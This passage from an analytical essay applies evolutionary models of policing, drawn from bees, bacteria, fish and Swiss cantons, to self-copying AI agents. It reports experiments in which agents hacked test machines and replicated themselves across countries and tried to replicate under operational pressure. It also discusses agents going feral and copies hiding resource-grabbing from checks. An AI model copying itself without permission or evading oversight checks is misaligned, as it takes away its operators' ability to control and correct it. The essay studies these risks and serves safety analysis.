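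Repressing competition reduced the fitness lost by cooperating but left relatedness among the interacting cells unchanged, so closer kinship could not have produced the result. In terms of Frank's formula, the treatment held each strain's share of the output constant, so a strain could do better only if its group produced more. However, the researchers did the policing, and no bacterium gave up any growth to repress another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether policing that reduces the police's own growth would have spread when rare or persisted.

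### People who could only gain by cooperating

A laboratory game with people gave a less clear result. In 2010, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and two colleagues changed the payoffs of the public goods game so that each unit a player contributed returned more than one unit to that player, instead of less. For example, if four players share a pool that multiplies contributions by five, each unit returns 1.25 to the person who gave it. Players should then contribute everything, whether they care only about money or about the group. People contributed more than in the ordinary game but still not everything, and they continued to see their group members as competitors.

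The models assume that members respond to the payoffs they actually face. Evolution can produce that response over many generations, but people in a laboratory have to work out the game in an hour or so. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) studied why contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. In games with 616 participants in Switzerland, they separated information about what others contributed from information about the player's own earnings. They concluded that players learning how to earn more explained the decline better than fair-minded players retaliating against cheats, the explanation many economists accept. In punishment experiments that show players both kinds of information, researchers may therefore mistake learning for a reaction to cheating.

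### Swiss cantons

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, studied Switzerland's 26 cantons, which have separate police forces but the same criminal code. He measured competition by registered crimes per inhabitant and policing by police spending per inhabitant. In place of relatedness he used a similarity index that falls as a canton's population grows and as its share of foreigners rises, with both weighted equally.

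| Canton | Population | Foreigners | Police spending per head (francs, 2008) | Crimes per 1,000 people (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 15,700 | 10% | 242 | 27 |
| Uri | 35,300 | 9% | 606 | 30 |
| Thurgau | 244,800 | 21% | 228 | 46 |
| Zürich | 1,351,300 | 24% | 630 | 87 |
| Geneva | 453,300 | 39% | 794 | 141 |

More similar cantons had less crime once he controlled for police spending, with correlations of −0.56, −0.71 and −0.81 in 2005, 2007 and 2009. They also spent less on police, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.59. The link with spending is loose, since Uri is among the most similar cantons on the index but spends about as much per head as Zürich.

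The third prediction was that more policing means less crime, but cantons that spent more on police had more crime in all three years, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. Kümmerli's explanation, which economists share, is that cantons with more crime hire more police. He therefore compared changes in spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 per 1,000 people. In the six that cut it, crime rose by 1.8, though with an uncertainty of 2.3. The correlation between the two changes was −0.44, which was just significant. Cantons did not yet record crime by a common method in those years, but he compared each canton with its own earlier figures.

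The same explanation weakens the second result. If crime attracts police, large and mixed cantons will have more police because they have more crime, whether or not anyone there responds to a lack of similarity. Large cantons also contain the cities, where commuters and visitors can commit crimes without being counted in the population.

The greatest weakness is the index, since neither a canton's size nor its share of foreigners measures relatedness. Taken literally, Frank's model predicts almost no difference between cantons. A random group of 15,700 people has a relatedness of 0.00006, and one the size of Zürich has even less, so stable competitiveness would be practically 1 in both. Kümmerli argues instead that people evolved to respond to signs of kinship when they lived in small groups, and still do. He also allows that people in small, homogeneous cantons may behave well because they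 expect to meet again and value their reputations. This explanation relies on reciprocity and doesn't require kinship.

Swiss taxpayers also have no choice about paying for the police. Comparing cantons can therefore show where policing is common and perhaps what it achieves, but not how individuals come to pay for it. Kümmerli proposed a laboratory experiment that would vary similarity directly, because correlations cannot establish causes.

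### Do animals cheat and punish at all?

Riehl and Frederickson (2016), in *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, questioned whether most animal groups have the problem that policing is supposed to solve. A cheat must have higher fitness than cooperators and reduce its partners' fitness. In their review, uncooperative individuals usually did worse than cooperators, and both cheating and punishment appeared rarer than biologists often suppose. An animal that helps little may just be young or in poor condition.

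Punishment also has a demanding definition. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* gives Clutton-Brock and Parker's classic version, in which one animal lowers another's payoff by cheating, the victim accepts a temporary loss to harm the cheat, and the cheat then cooperates more with that victim. Egg-eating in honeybees is policing in the broad sense but does not meet this definition, because the worker whose egg is eaten need not treat the bee that ate it any differently.

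Few studies of animals that share the care of young have met the standard. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* found that females neither punished partners that were absent from the nest nor nursed longer to compensate. The authors noted that punishment had turned up in only a few species with shared care, all of them cooperative breeders, in which helpers raise the young of a dominant pair.

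One of these species is the cichlid fish *Neolamprologus pulcher*. In *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, Naef and Taborsky (2020) prevented helpers from maintaining the territory and, separately, from defending the eggs. Breeders attacked the helpers that were kept from maintenance. The helpers that were kept from egg defence worked harder afterwards without being attacked, perhaps to prevent an attack. Zöttl, Schreier and Taborsky (2023), in *Coercion promotes alloparental care in cooperative breeders*, also found that coercion makes helpers of this species do more.

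### Why effective policing is hard to see

A group may be policed even if nobody sees any punishment, as the fish that worked harder before anyone attacked them show. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, argued that the most effective threats are those that animals rarely carry out. If every member avoids provoking the police, an observer sees neither cheating nor policing, and the group looks the same as one held together by self-restraint or one in which cheating doesn't pay. In ordinary honeybee colonies, only about 7 of 10,634 dissected workers had active ovaries. Someone who saw only that figure would conclude that honeybee workers have little interest in reproducing. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) call it acquiescence when individuals give up competing because policing would make the attempt fail.

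Researchers can distinguish these cases by trying to provoke punishment. Cant describes such a test on a coral-dwelling goby, a small fish whose groups form a queue by size, with each fish noticeably smaller than the one ahead. Biologists rarely see an eviction, but when experimenters paired fish that were too close in size, the larger one drove the smaller one out. In a second experiment, fish stopped feeding as they approached the size at which the fish ahead would evict them. Ågren and colleagues report that male superb fairy-wrens, which normally don't punish helpers, attack them after experimenters have prevented the helpers from helping.

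The same kind of test can show that a threat does not work. Dominant banded mongooses evict subordinate females that breed, but subordinates do not hold back from breeding to avoid eviction. Cant's explanation is that an evicted mongoose loses less than an evicted goby. She can abort her litter and return, whereas the goby can't shrink back to its earlier size and is unlikely to find another group. Threats also deter less when the police often punish the wrong animal, which is more likely in large groups.

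By this reasoning, egg-eating should be a weak deterrent, since a worker can easily replace a lost egg. That may be why it is so well documented. Workers keep laying a few eggs and the police keep eating them, so biologists can observe both. Published cases of policing may therefore over-represent the kinds that deter poorly, with the most effective deterrents remaining unseen until somebody interferes.

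Another approach is to remove the police, but this usually changes other things. A colony that loses its queen also loses the main source of its males, so workers have more reason to lay even if nobody had been policing them. In the model by Wenseleers and colleagues, however, the queen's presence alone lowers the proportion of laying honeybee workers only from 70 to 54 per cent, far above the 0.07 per cent found in ordinary colonies.

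Policing sometimes disappears without an experimenter removing it. The plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control over some of the DNA sequences that copy themselves around its genome. Ågren and colleagues report that this species now has more DNA derived from such sequences than related plants have in their entire genomes.

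## Which quantities in the models have a counterpart in self-copying AI agents?

The models of policing describe insects, microbes and people, but their formulas contain only traits, costs and numbers of descendants, so they could also describe self-copying programs, as long as those programs evolve. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and different variants spread at different rates. Policing also requires groups whose members share what they produce, with more productive groups leaving more copies.

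An AI agent combines a language model, which produces text, with software that lets the model run commands and use tools to work through a task in many steps. The agent's behaviour depends mainly on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its prompt, the written instructions it starts from.

### Can agents copy themselves?

To copy itself without help, an agent would have to obtain a computer, move its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests these steps separately. The first five models tested succeeded on many of the tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks progress on 11 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded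 more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves on a computer and staying there.

An agent's success rates on separate steps overstate its chance of completing them all. An agent with an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. UK AISI claims only that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, not that a model that passes them can.

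Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence by instructing agents to break into a test machine and set up a working copy of a model on it. Each machine had a single easy weakness and no defences. The table shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from their counts, includes the runs in which the agent refused to take part.

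| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success when the agent didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

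Air and colleagues report the rates excluding refusals, which is the right measure of skill. For evolution the last column matters more, because an agent that refuses leaves no copies. If inherited instructions affect how often agents refuse, selection will favour the instructions that agents accept.

The Claude and GPT agents were not reproducing in Lewontin's sense, because they had no access to their own weights and instead installed Qwen, which has public weights. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. In one test, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and the agent and its copies spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

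A lineage grows only if each copy leaves more than one working copy on average. If a third of attempts succeed, each copy has to make more than three attempts before somebody shuts it down. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, only 6 per cent of attempts succeeded at the third machine. At that rate, each copy would need about 17 attempts, each on a new vulnerable computer. UK AISI judged in its report that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions. The later results don't refute this, because the targets were so easy, but the skill improved quickly. The success rate of Claude Opus rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

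UK AISI had seen no agents try to copy themselves without being instructed to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents run a cluster of servers and can complete ordinary jobs, such as balancing the load, by making copies of themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study with this kind of set-up in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. The two findings are compatible if agents copy themselves only when it helps with an assigned job.

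Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it offers little evidence about the models that did best in the table. They also warned that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. A fully realistic test of replication would mean releasing a self-copying agent.

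### What copies inherit

Every copy in the chain across continents received the same weights, software and prompt. Inheritance was nearly perfect, but selection could not act because the copies had no inherited differences.

Such differences can arise in several ways. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list things that may persist from one copy to the next, including prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior without altering its original weights). They cite recent work on an agent that rewrites its prompt, skills and memory while it runs. If the agent then copied itself and passed these on, the new copies would differ from any it had made earlier.

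How an agent makes a copy also affects what the copy inherits. In some of the successful runs, agents downloaded the public version of the Qwen weights instead of transferring the ones on the host machine. The two were identical in that experiment, but a copy made this way would not inherit any further training its parent had received.

Rana and Singh propose that regulators check a system for five properties: the ability to create new instances, inherited persistence, sources of variation, selection pressures and access to the outside world. A system with all five contains a complete evolutionary loop. Tests of self-replication examine only the ability to create new instances and access to the outside world, so they don't show whether the copies would evolve.

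### Breeding or natural selection?

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems already undergo natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolutionary forces could make the most influential future agents selfish. He reasoned that selection usually produces selfish behaviour, that the conditions of AI development do not favour the exceptions, and that competition may also weaken the safety measures that would otherwise limit selection. In his view, competition among developers already determines which characteristics become common. He allowed that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this outcome.

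In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that his argument is not compelling as it stands. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, because people decide which systems to develop further, and companies, regulators and customers all prefer obedient and helpful ones. They agree that selection would become dangerous if AI systems went feral and reproduced without human control.

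In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a longer treatment, *Evolvable AI*. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestic and feral animals, but the three researchers found that comparison too reassuring. Boudry quotes their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* They argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many users do the selecting, and some will select for engagement or for evading filters. They also argue that breeders of cattle or corn select traits that leave the animal or plant as easy to control as before, whereas AI developers select for greater cognitive ability, which may make control harder.

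Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan and produced a great variety, so he considers it less likely that AI agents would converge on one selfish type. He adds that chess computers became far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. His best example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that uses a language model to write new versions of coding agents and keeps the promising ones. Müller and colleagues had described it as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents are used to produce new versions.

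Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), conceded that the replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argued that it makes uncontrolled selection possible. They also argued that breeders who can judge a complex system only by its behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic faults. In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that animal breeders worked for millennia without any knowledge of genetics. He also argued that when a deployed model deceives someone, its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

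Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually go feral. They still disagree about how soon that could happen and how quickly selfish traits would follow. Boudry says in one essay that evolving such traits would take thousands of generations of selection, and in the other that it would take millions. The chain of Qwen copies took about 54 minutes per generation, so a thousand generations would take just over five weeks and a million would take about a century. The difference between his two figures is large enough to change the conclusion, although real agents might run out of vulnerable machines long before reaching either.

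For policing, how agents are selected matters more than who selects them. Suppose a company runs agents in teams and regularly copies some of them. If it copies the agents that completed the most jobs, an agent can leave more copies by taking jobs from its teammates, even if the team gets less done. If it copies whole teams according to their joint output, an agent gains only by making its team more productive. The company does the selecting in both cases, but the first method favors agents that compete with their teammates. A domesticated population could therefore evolve the selfish behavior that policing represses, even if nobody wanted it.

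### Group size

In the models, a group is the set of individuals harmed by each other's competition. For AI agents, these are the agents that share a budget or a task. Copies of the same model that work for other customers are not in the group, even though their weights are identical. If a company runs a million copies in teams of ten with separate budgets, the group size N is 10.

One agent can belong to several groups of different sizes. A team of ten might share a task, while a hundred such teams share one department's computing budget. Taking a teammate's job harms the team, while using up the budget harms a thousand agents, so each kind of competition needs its own group size N. This matters most if policing has a fixed cost, because policing then can't start in large groups of strangers.

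What counts as an individual is also less obvious. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who describes AI systems made of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and disappear. In the models of repressed competition, an individual is something that can leave descendants with its own traits. An agent that ends with its task and passes on no traits doesn't count as one, however much computing it used.

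### Competitiveness

Competitiveness in a group of agents means taking computing time, or places for new copies, at the group's expense. An agent is competing if it holds processors it doesn't need while its teammates wait for them, but not if it uses twice as much computing time and gets twice as much done.

A parasite that takes more of its host's tissue turns it into offspring, but an agent that takes more computing time may just reason for longer. This wastes the group's budget, but the habit of taking more spreads only if extra computing time leads to more copies, for example if agents can use it to start new instances of themselves or if operators copy the agents that appear busiest.

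Operators can also stop agents from gaining by competing. If a scheduler gives every agent the same quota, each agent's share, z/Z in Frank's formula, is fixed at 1. Like the siderophore-producing bacteria whose competition the experimenters repressed, the agents then benefit from equality without using their own resources to enforce it.

The cost of competing, d, may be small, since requesting more processors takes an agent very little effort. But in Frank's model, even a low d prevents most escalation. If operators sometimes shut down agents that overuse resources, d should also include the risk of a shutdown, which could be its largest part.

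### Group productivity

In the models, a productive group leaves more descendants. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is the group's earnings, if they pay for more copies of its members. A productive group may not earn more, though, and its earnings may not go toward copying its members.

A group may produce more without getting room for more copies. If a data centre is full and each team keeps its ten places, a team that doubles its output gains no copies. This is the extreme form of kin competition, in which policing with a fixed cost can't invade at any group size.

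A more serious difficulty is that the new copies may not descend from the group's members. When a company needs more agents, it usually starts them from a stored master copy of the model. The master copy then works like an animal's germ line, and the running agents are like body cells, which don't give rise to new animals. Any competitiveness an agent learned while running disappears when it stops. Boudry's remark about deployed models describes this case. Policing could still be useful to the company, but evolution among the agents can't explain it. The exception is when a developer trains later versions on what earlier agents did, which lets some of an agent's behaviour reach the next generation indirectly.

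### Policing cost

Policing investment corresponds directly to the effort an agent spends reading other agents' logs, checking their requests or shutting them down. This effort uses computing time, among other resources.

Whether that part shrinks when the group produces less, as Frank assumed, depends on what else the agent could do with its computing time. If it can use the time only on the group's task, it gives up little by spending an hour on checking in an unproductive group. If it can sell the time or use it to make copies elsewhere, it gives up just as much however badly the group does, and policing becomes hard to start in large groups of strangers.

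Wrongful removals make up the rest, and when competitors are rare, they can reduce the group's output more than the computing used for checks does. Suppose 30 of a group's 1,000 agents are competitors, and each destroys as much output as one normal agent produces. A check that catches all 30 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others removes about 10 normal agents. The net gain is then the work of about 20 agents, or 2 per cent of the group's potential output, before subtracting the computing used for checks. A false alarm rate of 3 per cent would remove about 29 normal agents and cancel nearly all of the gain. The loss is smaller if the group can restart a wrongly removed agent from a stored version, as a honeybee queen refills most of the cells that workers empty by mistake.

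In Frank's formula, the individual that polices bears c, but the harm of a wrongful removal falls on the victim. When an agent polices a little more, its group's average investment in policing rises by r times that increase, so the agent bears the resulting mistakes at rate r. This rate is one tenth in a group of ten strangers and one in a group that shares the trait completely. Adding wrongful removals to c without multiplying them by r would make policing look harder to evolve among strangers than it is.

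Two features of software could make c much lower than in animals. An agent that learns to recognise a harmful adapter can send that knowledge to every other agent with almost no effort, whereas a bee that detects a worker-laid egg can't teach the rest of the colony. The operator may also run the checks and pay for them, in which case no agent loses fitness by policing and there are no second-order free riders. But the models don't predict whether the operator will keep running the checks.

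### Relatedness

In these models, r is the slope of a group's average for a trait against one member's inherited value. A slope depends only on differences, so anything all the copies share, including their weights, does not affect r. Identical weights therefore do not by themselves make r equal to 1, as it is for the cells of a clone. If agents differ in competitiveness because they have different instructions, memories or later training, r depends on how these are spread among the groups.

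For example, suppose that every agent has the same weights, works in a team of ten, and passes its instruction file on to its copies. Half of the files in the population include an instruction to claim any spare computing time.

| How teams get their files | Relatedness for competitiveness | Stable competitiveness in Frank's basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Every member has the same file | 1 | 0 |
| Same file at first, but each member has a 20 per cent chance of swapping it for a random one | 0.676 | 0.324 |
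| Same, with a 50 per cent chance | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| Each member has a random file | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the probability that two teammates both keep the original file is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so r is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.68. In the last row, the agents are unrelated for this trait even though their weights are identical.

Only inherited differences between agents affect r. For example, if an operator gives an agent a special instruction for one afternoon and its copies don't receive it, the agent's behaviour that afternoon doesn't change r.

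Relatedness can also differ between the two traits in Frank's condition, policing and competing. Suppose that the tendency to police lies in weights that a whole team shares, and the tendency to compete lies in memories that each agent keeps separately. In teams of ten, r is then 1 for policing and 0.1 for competing. If policing has a fixed cost c, it invades when the relatedness for policing, multiplied by one minus the relatedness for competing, exceeds c. The limit here is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, compared with 0.09 if both values are 0.1. Policing could therefore start much more easily in a clone whose members pick up different habits than in a group of strangers or a group of perfect copies, which has nothing to police.

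Measuring r would require data on a population in which agents differ, because r equals the share of the inherited variation in a trait that lies between groups. Suppose two agents in one team claim 1 and 3 more units of computing than their jobs need, and two agents in another team claim 3 and 5 more. The variance of the four values is 2 and the variance of the team averages (2 and 4) is 1, so r is 0.5.

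Measuring r in real agents would require a list of which agents shared a budget and a record of how much each one claimed on the same task. Agents in different jobs need different amounts, so differences in their ordinary use would partly reflect their jobs rather than the trait. A model's behaviour also varies by chance from one run to the next, and this variation within teams would make r look too low. Researchers would therefore have to run each agent several times, and compare agents with their copies to find out how much of the difference between agents is inherited.

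That last step requires knowing which agent descends from which. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and deployment settings so that auditors can apply safety thresholds. The same records would also provide the family trees needed to estimate relatedness.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Even if every quantity has a value, the models' predictions could be wrong. Frank's method assumes that mutations are random and have small effects. An agent that rewrites its own prompt can go from never policing to spending most of its effort on policing in a single edit. In Frank's model, such a large change spreads less easily than a small one. But goal-directed changes can also speed up evolution. If one agent in a hundred had a useful mutation, full policing would take 10,000 generations under Brandvain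 and Wade's rule, instead of ten billion.

The models also assume that traits pass only from parent to offspring, as Frank's parasites inherit their competitiveness. But agents can also pick up an adapter, a tool or a set of notes from an agent they don't descend from. Sharing within a team raises relatedness, and sharing between teams lowers it towards 1/N. Sharing between teams resembles the model by Boyd and colleagues in which people copy successful strangers, which makes groups too similar for competition between them to matter. An adapter that moves easily between agents can spread while harming every agent that uses it, as the P element spread through fruit flies. The evolving lineage would then be the adapter's, and the agents would be its hosts.

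Policing with delayed benefits, such as ostracism, also requires groups that stay together. An agent that spends effort on expelling a cheat gains nothing if the operator breaks up the team soon afterward. Policing that immediately protects the team's output is less affected, provided that members receive their share before the team dissolves.

Deliberate redesign is the hardest problem because the models contain nothing like it. A developer who notices excessive competition can retrain the model and replace all its copies within days, without waiting for policing to spread. Boudry relies on this when he notes that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by selecting against it in the next release. Agents might also write better checks on each other. But selection continues if some copies escape redesign. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which favour resistant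 bacteria, and Boudry accepts the comparison for agents that have gone feral. The models could still describe what happens among the copies that developers miss.

| Quantity | Counterpart among AI agents | Verdict | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing investment (a) | Effort an agent spends on checking or stopping others | Carries over | Fails if the operator does all the checking |
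| Policing cost (c) | Computing time used for checks, plus wrongful removals | Changes meaning | Other agents bear the removals; the computing part is fixed if the agent could use that time elsewhere |
| Competitiveness (z) | Taking computing time or copying slots at the group's expense | Changes meaning | Whether extra resources lead to extra copies |
| Cost of competing (d) | Effort of claiming resources, plus the risk of a shutdown | Carries over | Probably small unless operators punish overuse |
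| Group productivity | Earnings that pay for more copies of the group's members | Fails for agents started from a master copy | Whether new copies descend from the agents that earned the money |
| Kin competition | Related agents competing for a fixed number of places | Carries over | How much room a successful group can gain |
| Group size (N) | Agents that share a budget or a task | Carries over | May differ for each kind of competition |
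| Relatedness (r) | Share of inherited variation in one trait that lies between groups | Carries over as a slope, fails as a count of shared weights | How instructions, memories and later training are spread among groups |

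## What do the models predict for groups of AI copies, and what has been observed?

Nobody has measured what fraction of its fitness an AI agent loses by policing, so the three cases here are illustrations that assume a policing cost (c) of 0.01. Frank's cost shrinks along with the group's output, while the fixed cost stays at 0.01. The table shows how much a rare mutant's fitness changes per unit of policing.

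| Group | Relatedness (r) | Productivity without policing | Change in fitness, Frank's cost | Change in fitness, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Two lineages in equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.245 | +0.24 |
| 10 unrelated agents | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.089 | +0.08 |
| 98 unrelated agents | 0.0102 | 0.0102 | +0.01 | +0.0001 |
| 1,000 unrelated agents | 0.001 | 0.001 | +0.00099 | −0.009 |

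### Exact copies

Exact copies have no competition to suppress, so policing is worthwhile only if errors make some copies competitive. Suppose that a group of copies doubles each round for 30 rounds, that each competitor destroys as much output as a normal agent produces, and that policing removes competitors as they appear. Policing is then worthwhile if competitors would otherwise make up more than 1 per cent of the group. If competitors multiply at the normal rate, they reach that share when such errors occur in about one copy in 3,000 per round. If they multiply 20 per cent faster, about one in 120,000 is enough. A computer can check that a copied file matches the original, so most of these errors would probably arise later, when agents rewrite their notes or instructions.

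The result depends on competition between clones, because a clone that polices can then win places from one that doesn't. If a single clone fills all the available computers, selection acts only among its own members, and it favours members that compete with the others.

Movement between groups can also change the result. If members of large clones swap places with random copies from other clones, r falls below 0.99 once about one member in 200 has moved. Policing then invades with either kind of cost, provided that the clones differ in their inherited traits and competitiveness has had time to rise.

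### Two lineages in equal shares

Now suppose that every group combines two of many lineages in equal shares. Half the group shares any trait that a member inherited from the founder of its lineage, so r is 0.5 whether the group has ten members or a million. If one lineage polices fully, the group suppresses half of its competition and productivity rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The policing lineage has a fitness of about 0.74 with either kind of cost and its partner has 0.75, while members of unpoliced groups have 0.5.

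This only works if the whole lineage inherits the tendency to police. If one agent in a group of 1,000 rewrites its own instructions and starts policing, it polices alone, and r for that change is 0.001. r rises to 0.5 only when the agent's copies make up half the founders of a new group.

For policing to persist, groups must also differ in their mix of lineages. If every group were half one lineage and half another, all groups would be equally productive. The lineage that polices would have a fitness of 0.74 and the other 0.75, so policing would decline. This situation would arise if two companies each supplied half the agents on every team.

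Policing can spread even when some of the competition for new places is local. If policing has a fixed cost, it invades groups of two lineages unless about 99 per cent or more of that competition is within the group.

### Many unrelated lineages

Among unrelated agents, policing can invade any group of two or more under Frank's cost, but the fixed cost stops it at 98 members. If only a tenth of the cost is fixed, the limit is about 990.

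A developer might avoid the problem by installing policing in every agent from the start. In a group of 1,000 with a fixed cost, policing would persist only if average investment in it stayed above about 0.9. To remove the advantage of free riding, the agents would also have to be about ten times as competitive as they would be without policing. Agents that start out only mildly competitive would therefore lose their policing before they became competitive enough to sustain it.

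The fixed-cost limits assume that productive groups can win extra places. The limits also apply to related agents that move freely between groups, because this movement makes them unrelated.

### When a copy can hide

The three cases also assume that checks work. If agents hide their competing from half of all checks, each unit of policing is half as effective, which has the same effect on invasion as doubling c. With a fixed cost, the largest group of unrelated agents in which policing invades then falls from 98 to 48. If agents hide nine tenths of their competing, it falls to 8. A group split equally between two lineages can tolerate much more hiding, since policing invades as long as it catches more than 4 per cent of the competition.

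For copies that are exact apart from errors, policing becomes worthwhile when about 1 per cent of the group are competitors. If checks catch only a tenth of competitors, that threshold rises to about 10 per cent, so competitors that hide well could become fairly common before policing was worthwhile.

### Agents that can pay to punish

Experiments with language models can show whether agents will give up resources to restrain each other, though they can't test these predictions about evolution. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which grew by 60 per cent before the members split it equally. Agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one in which each member received 20 more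 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing others. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

The table compares some of the models with people who played the same kind of game in an earlier experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a choice as free riding if the agent contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riding | Punishments per reward |
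|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near zero (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, although punishing a cheat would have taken few tokens. If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the seventh gains 15.4 tokens by cheating and each of the others loses 4.6. If each of the six spent one token on punishment, the cheat would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. An agent punishing alone would have to spend six tokens to do the same, so it would gain overall only if the cheat then contributed for at least two rounds.

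Rewards move tokens between agents without destroying any, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. This could be a good reason to prefer rewards, but they discourage cheating only if contributors receive many more than cheats do. An agent could also contribute to the pool but keep its reward tokens instead of giving them to others, which would make it a second-order free rider.

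The cooperative models almost never punished. They may have contributed because others could punish them, or they may have been willing to contribute anyway. It is hard to tell which, because they nearly always chose the group with sanctions and so were rarely observed without them. The o3-mini results suggest that sanctions alone are not enough to secure high contributions, since its agents always joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens.

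The seven copies of o1-mini had identical weights, yet they chose to free ride most of the time, and some wrote that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally cooperated less than the others. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran two of the five reasoning set-ups only once, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. In checks on Llama and o1-mini, the main patterns largely held when the researchers changed the game's parameters or the wording of the prompt.

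### When strategies compete

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) included selection in an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. They had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice the amount given. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. They ran the experiment five times for each of three models.

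In one version, an agent could also punish its partner by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer than without the option. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7 per cent, with little effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, but ended up richer on average than without the option.

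So little punishment is unlikely to have changed the agents' behaviour directly. The prompt warned them that others might punish them, and that warning may have been enough. Chance could also explain the change, because runs with the same model differed widely. Without the punishment option, three of Claude's five runs developed cooperation and two did not. The successful runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the others with 44 and 47 per cent.

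Agents could also sanction each other by giving less to partners that had given little. Giving less saves resources, so this avoids the usual problem of who will give up resources to police others. However, an agent needs to know how its partner has behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents see only one earlier donation instead of a chain of up to three, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

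The experiment has inheritance and selection, but all 12 agents belong to one population, so no groups compete. An agent that spends one unit on punishment takes two units from one of its 11 rivals. This lowers the rivals' average by only 0.18 units, so the punisher falls behind most of them. Since the same two agents never meet again, any improvement in the punished agent's behaviour benefits other agents. Frank's model does not predict that costly punishment will spread under these conditions.

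### Restraint among 1,200 agents

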